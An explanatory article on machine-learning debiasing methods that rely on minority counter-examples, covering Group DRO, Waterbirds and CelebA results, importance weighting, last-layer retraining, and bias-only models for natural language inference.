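# Debiasing methods that rely on minority counter-examples, and the assumption that a dataset's bias is known in advance

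## Biased training data, counter-examples and prior knowledge of the bias

In machine learning, a debiasing method trains a classifier not to depend on a misleading cue in its training data. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. If nearly every training photograph of a waterbird has water behind the bird, a classifier can score well by detecting water, but it will misclassify a duck in a meadow. Many debiasing methods find the few training photographs that break the pattern and give them extra weight. This works only if such photographs exist, they are correctly labeled, and somebody has reason to think the pattern exists.

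### Standard training and spurious attributes

Training begins with a set of examples, each of them an input x paired with its label y. The classifier has a large number of adjustable parameters, which it uses to turn x into a probability for every class. A loss function then scores the result. The usual one for classification, cross-entropy, equals −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The loss is close to zero when p is close to 1, and it grows without limit as p shrinks. An algorithm adjusts the parameters in small steps to bring down the average loss over all n training examples:

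average loss = (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The technical name for this is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM; "standard training" means the same thing.

The formula doesn't distinguish good reasons for an answer from bad ones, so a model can use any property of the input that lowers the average. This includes spurious attributes, which predict the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training set was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network learned these positions, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than random guessing once the shapes moved. Practitioners normally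 split one collection at random into a training set and a test set, so an ordinary test set contains the same cue and can't show that the model relies on it.

### Bias-aligned examples, counter-examples and groups

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) divides the training data by whether a classifier that used only the spurious attribute would label each example correctly. Examples it would get right are bias-aligned, such as a waterbird over water. Examples it would get wrong are counter-examples, such as a waterbird on land or a landbird over water. Many papers call these bias-conflicting or minority samples. A bird against a plain white backdrop is bias-neutral, since the backdrop doesn't suggest either label. Ahn, Kim and Yun (2022) concede in a footnote to *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-Sample Gradient* that the division is less clear in practice. A photograph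 of a field with a strip of pond in it, for example, is hard to classify as land or water.

A group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. For example, two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is test accuracy on the group where the model does worst. *NeuronTune* (2025) defines it as the minimum of Acc(f, g) over all groups g.

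High average accuracy can hide very low accuracy on one group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell blond from dark hair on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which gender is the spurious attribute. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. With standard training, the network reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

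Much larger models show gaps of the same kind. *CueClash* (2026) tests vision-language models on spatial relations in pictures, where a cue in the flat image can point to the right or wrong answer. At the middle difficulty level, GPT-5.5 answered 96.0% of questions correctly when the cue pointed to the right answer and 61.0% when it pointed to the wrong one. Claude Opus 5.5 had a gap of 21 points. Both ran at low reasoning effort, so the figures may overstate the gap at full effort.

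### Why standard training picks up the cue

A hypothetical training set has 1,000 images of birds, of which 950 are bias-aligned and 50 are counter-examples. A rule based on the background predicts "waterbird" exactly when the image contains water. It gets all 950 aligned images right and all 50 counter-examples wrong, an error of 5%. A rule based on the bird's shape is wrong on 10% of each kind of image, so it makes 95 + 5 = 100 mistakes, an error of 10%. The background rule therefore has half the overall error of the shape rule, although its accuracy on the counter-examples is zero.

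Upweighting an example means multiplying its loss, or repeating the example, so that it counts for more in training. If each counter-example gets a weight of 19 (950 divided by 50), the total weight is 950 + 50 × 19 = 1,900. The background rule's mistakes then weigh 950, so its weighted error is 50%, no better than chance. The shape rule's mistakes weigh 95 + 5 × 19 = 190, so its error stays at 10%.

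The two rules switch order at a weight well below 19. If each counter-example has weight w, the background rule's error is 50w / (950 + 50w), which passes 10% when w is about 2.1. At a weight of 19, the two kinds of image carry equal total weight, so 50 images make up half of the evidence, which lowers the effective sample size.

This arithmetic depends on the shape rule being noisy. If shape predicted the label perfectly, its average error would be zero and weighting ought to be unnecessary. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built such a case in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, and standard training still relied on the cue. Each of their 1,000 training examples was a list of 300 numbers. One number gave the label exactly. Another, the cue, was ten times as large and agreed with the label in 90% of examples. The other 298 were random noise.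 A linear model classified every training example correctly but got fewer than 40% right on test data where the cue agreed with the label in only 10% of examples.

Their explanation uses the margin, which is the model's output with a positive sign when the prediction is correct, so a larger margin means a more confident correct answer. On data that a linear rule can separate, standard training converges towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Because the cue's numbers are large, a small weight on it is enough to give nine tenths of the data that margin. The model fits the remaining tenth, the counter-examples, using the random noise specific to each one. Consistent with this, *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports that after training, a fixed disturbance of the input flips predictions on counter-examples far more often than on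 aligned examples.

Margins are probably not the only cause. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, split the output of a linear network into components and followed each one through training. The error along a component shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, t is time and λ is a constant for that component that depends on the data. When the centres of the data clusters lie at right angles to one another, λ equals the average variance within clusters plus π·m², where π is the cluster's share of the data and m is the distance of its centre from the origin. If m is 1 and the variance is 0.1, a cluster with 95% of the data has λ = 1.05 and one with 5% has λ = 0.15, so the network learns the large cluster's component seven times as fast.

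The imbalance also remains after training. The final weight on a component is π·m divided by the same λ, which gives about 0.90 for the large cluster and 0.33 for the small one. With no variance inside the clusters, both weights would be 1, so the imbalance comes from this variance as well as from the difference in cluster size. Lim and colleagues show that it can persist when training constrains the margins.

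Nam and colleagues found that a spurious attribute biases a network only when it is easier to learn than the intended one. In their experiments, colour biased a network trained to classify digits, but the digit's shape hardly affected one trained to classify colours. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) draws a related distinction between a feature's predictivity (how well it indicates the label) and its availability (how easily a network can extract it). Networks sometimes rely on the less predictive of two features because it is more available.

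### Statistical bias and social unfairness

"Bias" here means that an attribute predicts the label in one dataset but will not do so elsewhere. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) surveys the word's meanings and finds that the great majority of published research on bias in machine learning is instead about social discrimination. Its example of the statistical sense used here is a dataset in which every picture of a snowmobile also contains snow. A classifier trained on it may miss snowmobiles indoors, an error that is unlikely to wrong anyone.

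The two senses overlap where the spurious attribute is a social category, as gender is in CelebA. A correlation can also be socially harmful without being statistically spurious. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) discusses software that detects toxic comments. Minorities are frequent targets of online abuse, so the correlation between mentions of them and toxicity is real and stable, and is not spurious by the statistical definition. A detector that uses it will still flag harmless comments that contain the word "gay". Removing a spurious attribute therefore does not guarantee fair treatment. Of the 287 papers on spurious correlations that Bell and Wang classified, 44% objected to such correlations because they fail to generalise and 28% because they do harm, with some papers in both counts.

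### Three levels of prior knowledge

Giving each of the 50 counter-examples a weight of 19 requires someone to identify them first. How they do that depends on what they already know about the bias.

The bias is labelled when every training example is annotated with the spurious attribute. The user then knows all the groups and can weight them directly, or can minimise the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, as Sagawa and colleagues did with group distributionally robust optimisation. This method needs each example's group during training, but not when the model is in use. People have to supply the annotations, usually by hand, and must already know which attribute to annotate.

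Some debiasing methods assume that the user knows which cue causes the bias but has no annotations for it. They might, for instance, train a model that can use only the cue and steer a second model away from it, or alter the data so that the cue stops helping. Nam and colleagues cite earlier work on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which found that classifiers relied on texture more than shape. The same work then used restyled images to train classifiers that relied on shape. Identifying the texture bias took a careful series of experiments. Ahn and colleagues doubt that people can do this in general, since nobody can foresee which biases a large dataset gathered from the web will contain.

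When the bias is only presumed, the user has neither annotations nor a description of it. Methods for this case assume that the dataset contains some strong cue and that a network will learn it before anything else. According to *BiasEdit* (2026), many of these methods train an auxiliary biased model, meant to learn the spurious attribute, and upweight the examples on which it has a high loss. Ahn and colleagues instead sample each example with a probability proportional to the size of its gradient in the auxiliary model, which measures how strongly the example would still change that model's parameters.

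Methods at this last level often still need group labels for tuning, even though they train without them. Many rely on signals from early in training, so the user must decide when to stop training the first model. Kumar notes that researchers typically make that choice with a group-labelled validation set, which is held-out data with the spurious attribute annotated. Kumar's own procedure avoids these labels by using the fragile predictions described above to find counter-examples. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, most of the way to the 85.8% reached with the true group labels.

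### Two complaints

In *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Duboudin, Dellandréa and colleagues (2023) object that debiasing methods "make heavy use of minority counter-examples" and "require to know in advance if a dataset is biased".

Duboudin and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on counter-examples. Upweighting rare examples may inflate outliers that training should ignore, especially annotation errors, for which they cite an average rate of 3.3% in common image datasets. At that rate, the 1,000 bird images would include about 33 wrong labels, alongside 50 counter-examples. A landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird" contradicts the background rule just as a real counter-example does, so a method that upweights the images the rule gets wrong would upweight both. Some datasets, such as synthetic ones with little variety, may also contain no counter-examples.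 Finally, Duboudin and colleagues think searching for counter-examples is often unnecessary. A waterbird over water still has a waterbird's body, so the 950 aligned images contain the information the classifier should use, even though the background is an easier cue. They built three datasets without counter-examples to test that idea.

They call knowing that a dataset is biased "often an unrealistic hypothesis". Some cues, such as backgrounds, are obvious, but others are inconspicuous, such as marks in medical images that differ between hospitals. The criticism also applies to methods that only assume a bias exists, because the user must still know that the bias is strong and that whatever a network learns first can be discarded without loss. In a dataset with no strong cue, a network may learn the right feature first, and the images it gets wrong may simply be hard or mislabelled.

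A method can be open to one of these criticisms but not the other. Complete background labels identify the bias exactly, but they don't help with an empty group, because it has no examples to upweight. A dataset can also contain many counter-examples to a cue that nobody has thought to look for.

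## Waterbirds: training with the background labelled

When every training image has a background label, the counter-examples are already known, so the only decision left is how to use the labels. The obvious method, multiplying the loss of the rare images, often achieves very little on a large neural network.

### Two datasets with known groups

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds in 2019 by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background. Its 4,795 images consist of 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water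 and only 56 waterbirds on land.

In the validation and test sets, unlike in the training set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, because a random sample would contain too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a developer would not normally have such a balanced validation set, and that tuning on a skewed one would probably be harder and noisier.

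The CelebA hair-colour task uses real photographs. Besides the 1,387 blond men, its training images show 71,629 dark-haired women, 66,874 dark-haired men and 22,880 blond women. Gender is a more one-sided cue here than the background is in Waterbirds. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so a rule based on gender alone would be most accurate if it never answered "blond". Gender can still mislead a network that also uses the hair, because so few of the men are blond.

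### Group DRO

In the average loss over Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the total. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces that average with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ), where L_g(θ) = (1/n_g) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the n_g examples in group g

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The name comes from a more general idea, which is to list the test distributions a model might meet and to minimise the loss on the worst of them. In Group DRO the list contains every possible mixture of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest one, and the worst mixture is simply the worst group on its own. The objective therefore has an equivalent form with a weight q_g for each group, where the weights are non-negative and add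 up to 1:

minimise over θ, maximise over q: Σ q_g · L_g(θ)

Sagawa and colleagues solve this by adjusting the weights and the parameters in turn. Each step of their algorithm goes as follows.

1. Pick a group g at random, with the same chance for every group, and draw one example from it.
2. Compute the loss on that example and multiply q_g by exp(η_q · loss), where η_q is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
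4. Move the parameters against the gradient of the loss, scaled by the group's weight: θ ← θ − η_θ · q_g · ∇loss.

In practice, training uses small batches instead of single examples. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, write the weight update for whole groups at once, with each new weight q_g proportional to the old q_g times exp(η_q · L_g).

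Suppose the four Waterbirds groups start with equal weights and η_q is 0.1. The loss is 2.0 on waterbirds on land, 1.0 on landbirds on water and 0.1 on each of the two large groups. If these losses held for ten updates, the weights would become about 60%, 22%, 9% and 9%. In real training, the loss of the heavily weighted group falls, and its weight then stops growing relative to the others. An earlier algorithm put all the weight on the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they prove that the error of their gradual version shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. The guarantee does not cover neural networks, because their losses are non-convex.

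Fixed weights based on group size, such as the weight of 19 given to each counter-example earlier, don't account for how hard each group is to fit. A small group may be easier to fit than a large one, and Group DRO adjusts its weights accordingly. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights always gives the same solution as Group DRO, but finding it is as hard as solving the original problem. For non-convex losses, such a set may not exist.

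### The results of 2019

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network at the time. They compared standard training with Group DRO under three levels of regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Regularisation | Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
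| Ordinary | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With ordinary settings, all four models correctly classified at least 99.9% of the images in every training group. They had fitted the 56 waterbirds on land and the 1,387 blond men, but that fit did not generalize to new images of the same kinds.

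The penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, which discourages large parameters. Sagawa and colleagues raised λ from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. For early stopping, they trained for a single epoch, or pass through the data, instead of 300 for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA. Either measure kept the networks from fitting every training image, so some had to be misclassified. Under the strong penalty on Waterbirds, standard training got only 35.7% of its worst training group right, while Group DRO got 97.5%. Regularisation alone lowered accuracy on the worst group. It helped only when combined with an objective that protected that group, and average accuracy then fell by about one to four points compared with standard training at the usual settings.

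Models still generalised less well on small groups. In the penalised Waterbirds model, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, with C chosen on the validation set. At C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,498, so training pushes the small group's loss lower. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. With a wider search over settings, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, compared with 88.0% and 83.3% for fixed weights.

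They also tested Group DRO with imperfect knowledge of the bias. They replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant labels, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which split CelebA into 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, about eight points below the result with the true attribute and 41 points above standard training under the same penalty. So Group DRO can work with a rough description of the bias, at least if one of the labels is closely related to the real cue.

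### Why weights lose their force

A model with zero loss on every training example is optimal for the average loss, any weighted loss and Group DRO, because its loss is also zero on every group and under every weighting. The choice of objective therefore gives no reason to prefer one such model over another. Modern networks have enough parameters to come very close to zero loss on every training example.

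Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, but the loss weights still matter less as training continues. With two classes, a correct answer with a large margin m has a loss of about e^(−m). Multiplying this by 19 gives e^(−(m − 2.94)), the same as reducing the margin by 2.94. That is a large reduction when margins are around 3, but training keeps increasing them, and at a margin of 300 it hardly matters. For linear models, theorists had already proved that the final decision boundary is the one with the widest margin, whatever the weights.

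Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether ordinary networks behave this way in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but for most weightings this effect disappeared after enough epochs. Networks with different weights eventually agreed on 82% of labels, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. A penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton object that developers would then have to tune the penalty to get the weighting they want, even though the two have no clear connection. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal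 account of the fading in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

Byrd and Lipton also found that some effect persisted in networks with batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals between layers. The ResNet-50 has this step, which may partly explain why Group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds even with ordinary regularisation. However, Group DRO gained nothing on CelebA.

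Zhai and colleagues extended the argument to weights that change during training, as Group DRO's do. Their simplest case is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Every update adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters, and the weights affect only the size of those multiples. The parameters therefore equal their starting values plus a combination of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the labels, so any weighting that drives the training loss to zero must reach the same parameters. They demonstrated this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using standard training, fixed weights and Group DRO.

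They prove a similar result for very wide networks. A penalty changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to leave a noticeable training loss. If that loss is below ε, the model's outputs differ from those of standard training by at most an amount on the order of √ε. The theorems assume training without early stopping, and the networks used in practice are not infinitely wide. Still, the theory is consistent with the 2019 table, where Group DRO made a large difference on both datasets only when the networks no longer fit all their training images.

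The weights also don't remove the preference for the background. Puli and colleagues traced this preference to training's tendency to keep parameters small, which leaves the model to fit the counter-examples through random noise. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call such fitting memorisation and explain that every memorised example makes the parameters larger. In the earlier set of 1,000 birds, a model that uses the background has to memorise the 50 counter-examples, while one that uses the noisy shape rule has to memorise the 100 birds that rule gets wrong. Using the background therefore requires smaller parameters. Giving the counter-examples a weight of 19 does not change how many examples either model has to memorise.

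Their experiments support this. They trained networks of increasing width on CelebA with the groups weighted equally. The narrowest misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group and 25.6% of its worst test group. The widest made no training errors but misclassified more than 60% of its worst test group. In simulated data, increasing model size no longer hurt worst-group accuracy when they replaced the spurious feature with noise or made the groups equally large. They also proved that, in a constructed case with about 2,000 aligned examples for every counter-example, a sufficiently large model misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group. A small model trained with group weights misclassifies less than a quarter.

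### Balancing the groups by discarding images

If the number of examples a model must memorise determines which rule it learns, removing aligned examples should work better than upweighting counter-examples. Keeping only 50 of the 950 aligned images, along with the 50 counter-examples, leaves 100 images. A model that uses the background rule still has to memorise 50 of them, but one that uses the shape rule, which is wrong on a tenth of the images, now has to memorise only 10.

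Group subsampling randomly cuts every group to the size of the smallest. This shrinks Waterbirds to 224 images and CelebA to 5,548 (3.4% of CelebA's original size). In the 2020 experiments, a large network trained on the reduced CelebA set had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best network trained on all the data with weighting. Average error was about 11% for both. Larger models did better on the worst group with subsampling but worse with weighting.

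Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) ran a broader comparison in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, ran each five times, and kept the combination and epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. On Waterbirds, subsampling reached 89.1%, drawing from each group equally often reached 87.6%, and Group DRO reached 87.1%. On CelebA the figures were 85.6%, 84.3% and 86.9%. These differences are mostly within the variation between runs, which was 3.4 points for Group DRO on Waterbirds. Subsampling was faster, though, taking 5 minutes per epoch over four datasets instead of 39.

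Standard training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds in the same comparison, far above the 60.0% reported in 2019. It used group labels to choose the settings and the stopping point, but not in training. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell by 15.6 points for standard training, 14.9 for Group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

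### Retraining only the last layer

In most image classifiers, a stack of layers turns the image into a list of numbers, called features, and a final linear layer weights those features to produce the answer. A network that misclassifies a waterbird in a forest may lack features for the bird, or it may have them but give too much weight to the forest features.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) separated these possibilities in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network normally on a version of Waterbirds with the usual 95% match between bird and background, and it scored 73.8% on the worst group. When they tested it on the same kinds of bird against plain grey, it scored 93.7%. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%. Another network, trained without any counter-examples, scored 38.4% on the ordinary test images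 but 94% on the grey ones. Both networks trained with misleading backgrounds had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as the one trained on grey.

Their remedy, based on this finding, takes little computation. They keep the normally trained network but replace its last layer with a new one, fitted on a small set in which all groups are equally large. The new layer is a logistic regression on the network's features, with a penalty that lets it drop irrelevant ones. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the results. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, close to the best Group DRO results of 91.4% and 88.9%.

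The comparison is slightly uneven because the new layer learns from the validation set, which in Waterbirds is balanced between land and water backgrounds. Based on the proportions Sagawa and colleagues give, it should contain roughly 140 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues answer that almost every competing method already uses the validation set's background labels for tuning, and that anyone who has them might as well train on them.

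Reusing the training images to retrain the last layer works less well, probably because the network has memorised them. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) found in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* that a trained network's features separated small groups from large ones more clearly on images it had never seen than on its training images. They therefore set aside part of the training data (30% in one Waterbirds experiment) and used it to retrain only the last layer with Group DRO. When they applied Group DRO to the whole network, validation accuracy became unstable after about 100 epochs, although training accuracy stayed near 100%.

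These results suggest that much of the problem on Waterbirds and CelebA lies in how the last layer weights the features. They may also explain Group DRO's advantage, which came from a better last layer rather than better features. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), retraining the last layer brought a standard network to 91.1% and a Group DRO network to 90%, with a similar pattern on the paper's other datasets.

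The conclusion has limits. The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they could already represent many kinds of object before training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks without pretraining, on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder object below. When the digit always agreed with the label and the object was a car or a truck, retraining the last layer could not fully recover the object. Retraining the last layer also only partly reduced an ImageNet network's reliance on texture. Doing so on restyled images raised the share of its decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve results for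 the worst group but leaves the model open to spurious cues.

### Waterbirds in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods have added little to these scores. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, combine a worst-group loss with a term that discourages the last layer from using feature differences between backgrounds. They report 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. The Waterbirds figure is slightly below the score last-layer retraining reached in 2022.

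Differences of a point or two mean little on Waterbirds, because the reported results for Group DRO alone vary by about 13 points with tuning and set-up, far more than the gap between the leading methods. Park and colleagues list it at 78.6%, a figure taken from a 2023 benchmark, while Idrissi and colleagues measured 87.1% and the original paper reported 91.4%. In *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) no longer test the ordinary version of the problem, because the established methods perform alike on it and further tuning brings no gain.

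Waterbirds is also limited by its small number of groups. Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) describe it as the most used benchmark of its type, but it has only two kinds of background. Their *Stylized Meta-Album* combines 20 classes with 20 visual styles, which gives 400 groups in each of its 12 datasets. Simple balancing remained competitive there, but the ranking of the methods changed as the number of groups grew.

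Shen and colleagues made CelebA harder by removing all blond men with glasses from the training and validation sets, then testing on blond men who wore them. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell to 59.2%, and last-layer retraining reached 65.5%. Their method, which also trains against small changes to the features within each group, reached 82.8%. Every training image had a correct group label, but the labels recorded only gender and hair colour, not glasses.

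## Sentence pairs: using a model of a known word cue

Waterbirds and CelebA label the cue on every training image, but text datasets rarely do, even when researchers know which words predict the answer. One solution is to build a small model that uses only the known cue and treat the examples it gets wrong as counter-examples. In *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) counted papers on models that depend on an unwanted attribute. The attribute was known and labelled in 246 papers, unknown in 30, and known but unlabelled in only 8. Their search began with machine-learning and fairness conferences, so it may have missed much of the language research, where several groups worked on this last case in 2019 and 2020.

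### Cues in natural language inference

In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (implies that it is true), contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). Two large English training sets are SNLI, with about 549,000 pairs based on image captions, and MultiNLI, with about 393,000 pairs from more varied sources. For both, crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

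*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) shows how this task leaves patterns in the text. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks. The worker contradicted it by writing that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks", and wrote the neutral sentence by adding a purpose, to help provide for her family. When many workers write this way, "not" predicts contradiction and a purpose clause predicts neutral, regardless of the premise.

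A classifier can therefore often predict the label without reading the premise. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) gave BERT, a pretrained language model, only the hypotheses. It reached 61.8% accuracy on SNLI and 52.5% on MultiNLI, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label.

Another cue is word overlap. If every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the label is usually entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,158 MultiNLI training pairs that fit this rule and 261 that break it. The counter-examples make up less than 0.1% of the training pairs. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't ("I don't care" and "I care"), so a network could account for them by using negation as a second cue while still relying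 on word overlap.

McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set of 30,000 template-generated pairs in which every hypothesis uses only words from its premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in half the pairs, so the overlap rule fails on the other half. Those include pairs that swap roles ("The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors") and pairs whose hypothesis is a fragment of the premise ("The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced").

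A BERT model fine-tuned on MultiNLI scored 84% on that dataset's test set. On HANS it labelled nearly all the entailed pairs correctly but did far worse than chance on the rest, with 0% on pairs with swapped roles. Crowd workers scored 75% on HANS's entailed pairs and 77% on the others, so the overlap rule probably did not cause their errors.

Adding 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data largely solved the problem for BERT without lowering accuracy on MultiNLI. These pairs are manufactured counter-examples, and BERT did not always improve on sentence types left out of them. Bias-only models are meant to achieve a similar effect with the original data.

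### From a description to a weight

*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) describes the overlap cue with five numbers that a program can compute for any pair, including the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise and whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise. The bias-only model is a linear classifier trained on these numbers. They don't capture who visited whom, so where the model predicts the label well, the cue was probably enough. The model's output also covers mild counter-examples to the cue, such as an entailed pair with few shared words.

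Let b be the probability that the bias-only model gives to the true label, and p the main model's probability for that label. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by 1 − b:

loss = −(1 − b) · log p

The second method, a product of experts, multiplies the two models' probabilities for every label and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b), loss = −log p̂ for the true label

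Here p and b stand for the full lists of probabilities. Training changes only the main model, which then makes predictions on its own. If the bias-only model already gives the right answer, the product is close to correct, so the main model learns little from that example.

The table works this through for two examples, with just two possible answers, entailment and non-entailment.

| Bias-only model's probability for the true label | Weight under reweighting | Product when the main model gives 0.5 | Product when the main model gives 0.9 |
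|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Under reweighting, the second example always counts nine times as much as the first. Under the product, the ratio changes during training. The push on the main model's score for the true label equals 1 minus the product's probability for that label, so it starts at 0.1 for the first example and 0.9 for the second, which is also a ratio of nine. Once the main model gives the true label a probability of 0.9 in both examples, the pushes are about 0.01 and 0.5. The product therefore keeps training the main model on a counter-example it already gets right, until the main model's confidence outweighs the bias-only model's mistake.

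The product adds 2.2 (the logarithm of 9) to the first example's margin and subtracts 2.2 from the second's. The effect of this shift should fade with long training, like that of loss weights in large image networks, but researchers usually fine-tune BERT for only a few epochs.

Clark and colleagues also found a case where reweighting helps little. They added a digit to each MultiNLI hypothesis that ruled out one label but didn't help choose between the other two. The bias-only model gave the true label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal. Reweighting reached 70.4% accuracy on test data with random digits, close to the 68.1% of standard training. The product reached 77.3%, probably because it uses the probabilities of all three labels. They conclude that reweighting needs at least a few examples free of the bias.

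The product's weakness is that its derivation assumes the cue is independent of the rest of the input, given the label. When Clark and colleagues added a second marker that showed whether the cue was reliable, the main model learned to cancel out the bias-only model where the cue was unreliable. On those examples, it gave the label suggested by the cue an average probability of 22.5%, below the 33% of an unbiased model.

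### Gains on HANS, losses on MultiNLI

With BERT and the overlap features, reweighting raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 69.2% and lowered it on MultiNLI from 84.2% to 83.5%. The product reached 67.9% on HANS and 83.0% on MultiNLI. An older recurrent network started near chance on HANS and gained only two to three points there, while losing about two on MultiNLI.

The average HANS score obscures a large shift in accuracy between the dataset's two halves. In a later comparison, Clark and colleagues' product model scores 71.2% on non-entailed pairs and 64.7% on entailed ones, while a standard BERT model scores 26.7% and 98.1%. New errors on entailed pairs, which fit the cue, offset much of the improvement on non-entailed pairs, which are the counter-examples.

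He et al. independently developed the same product and tested it with several bias-only models. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of non-entailed pairs a model finds with the share of its non-entailment answers that are correct. When the bias-only model used handcrafted overlap and negation features, BERT's F1 on HANS rose from 7.8 to 70.9 for reordered words and from 0.4 to 41.2 for subsequences. BERT's MultiNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.7%, while two weaker networks lost about 9 and 13 points.

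Deleting the examples that the bias-only model got right worked much worse. With the same features, it cut BERT's MultiNLI accuracy to 51.7% and made BERT label most entailed HANS pairs as non-entailed.

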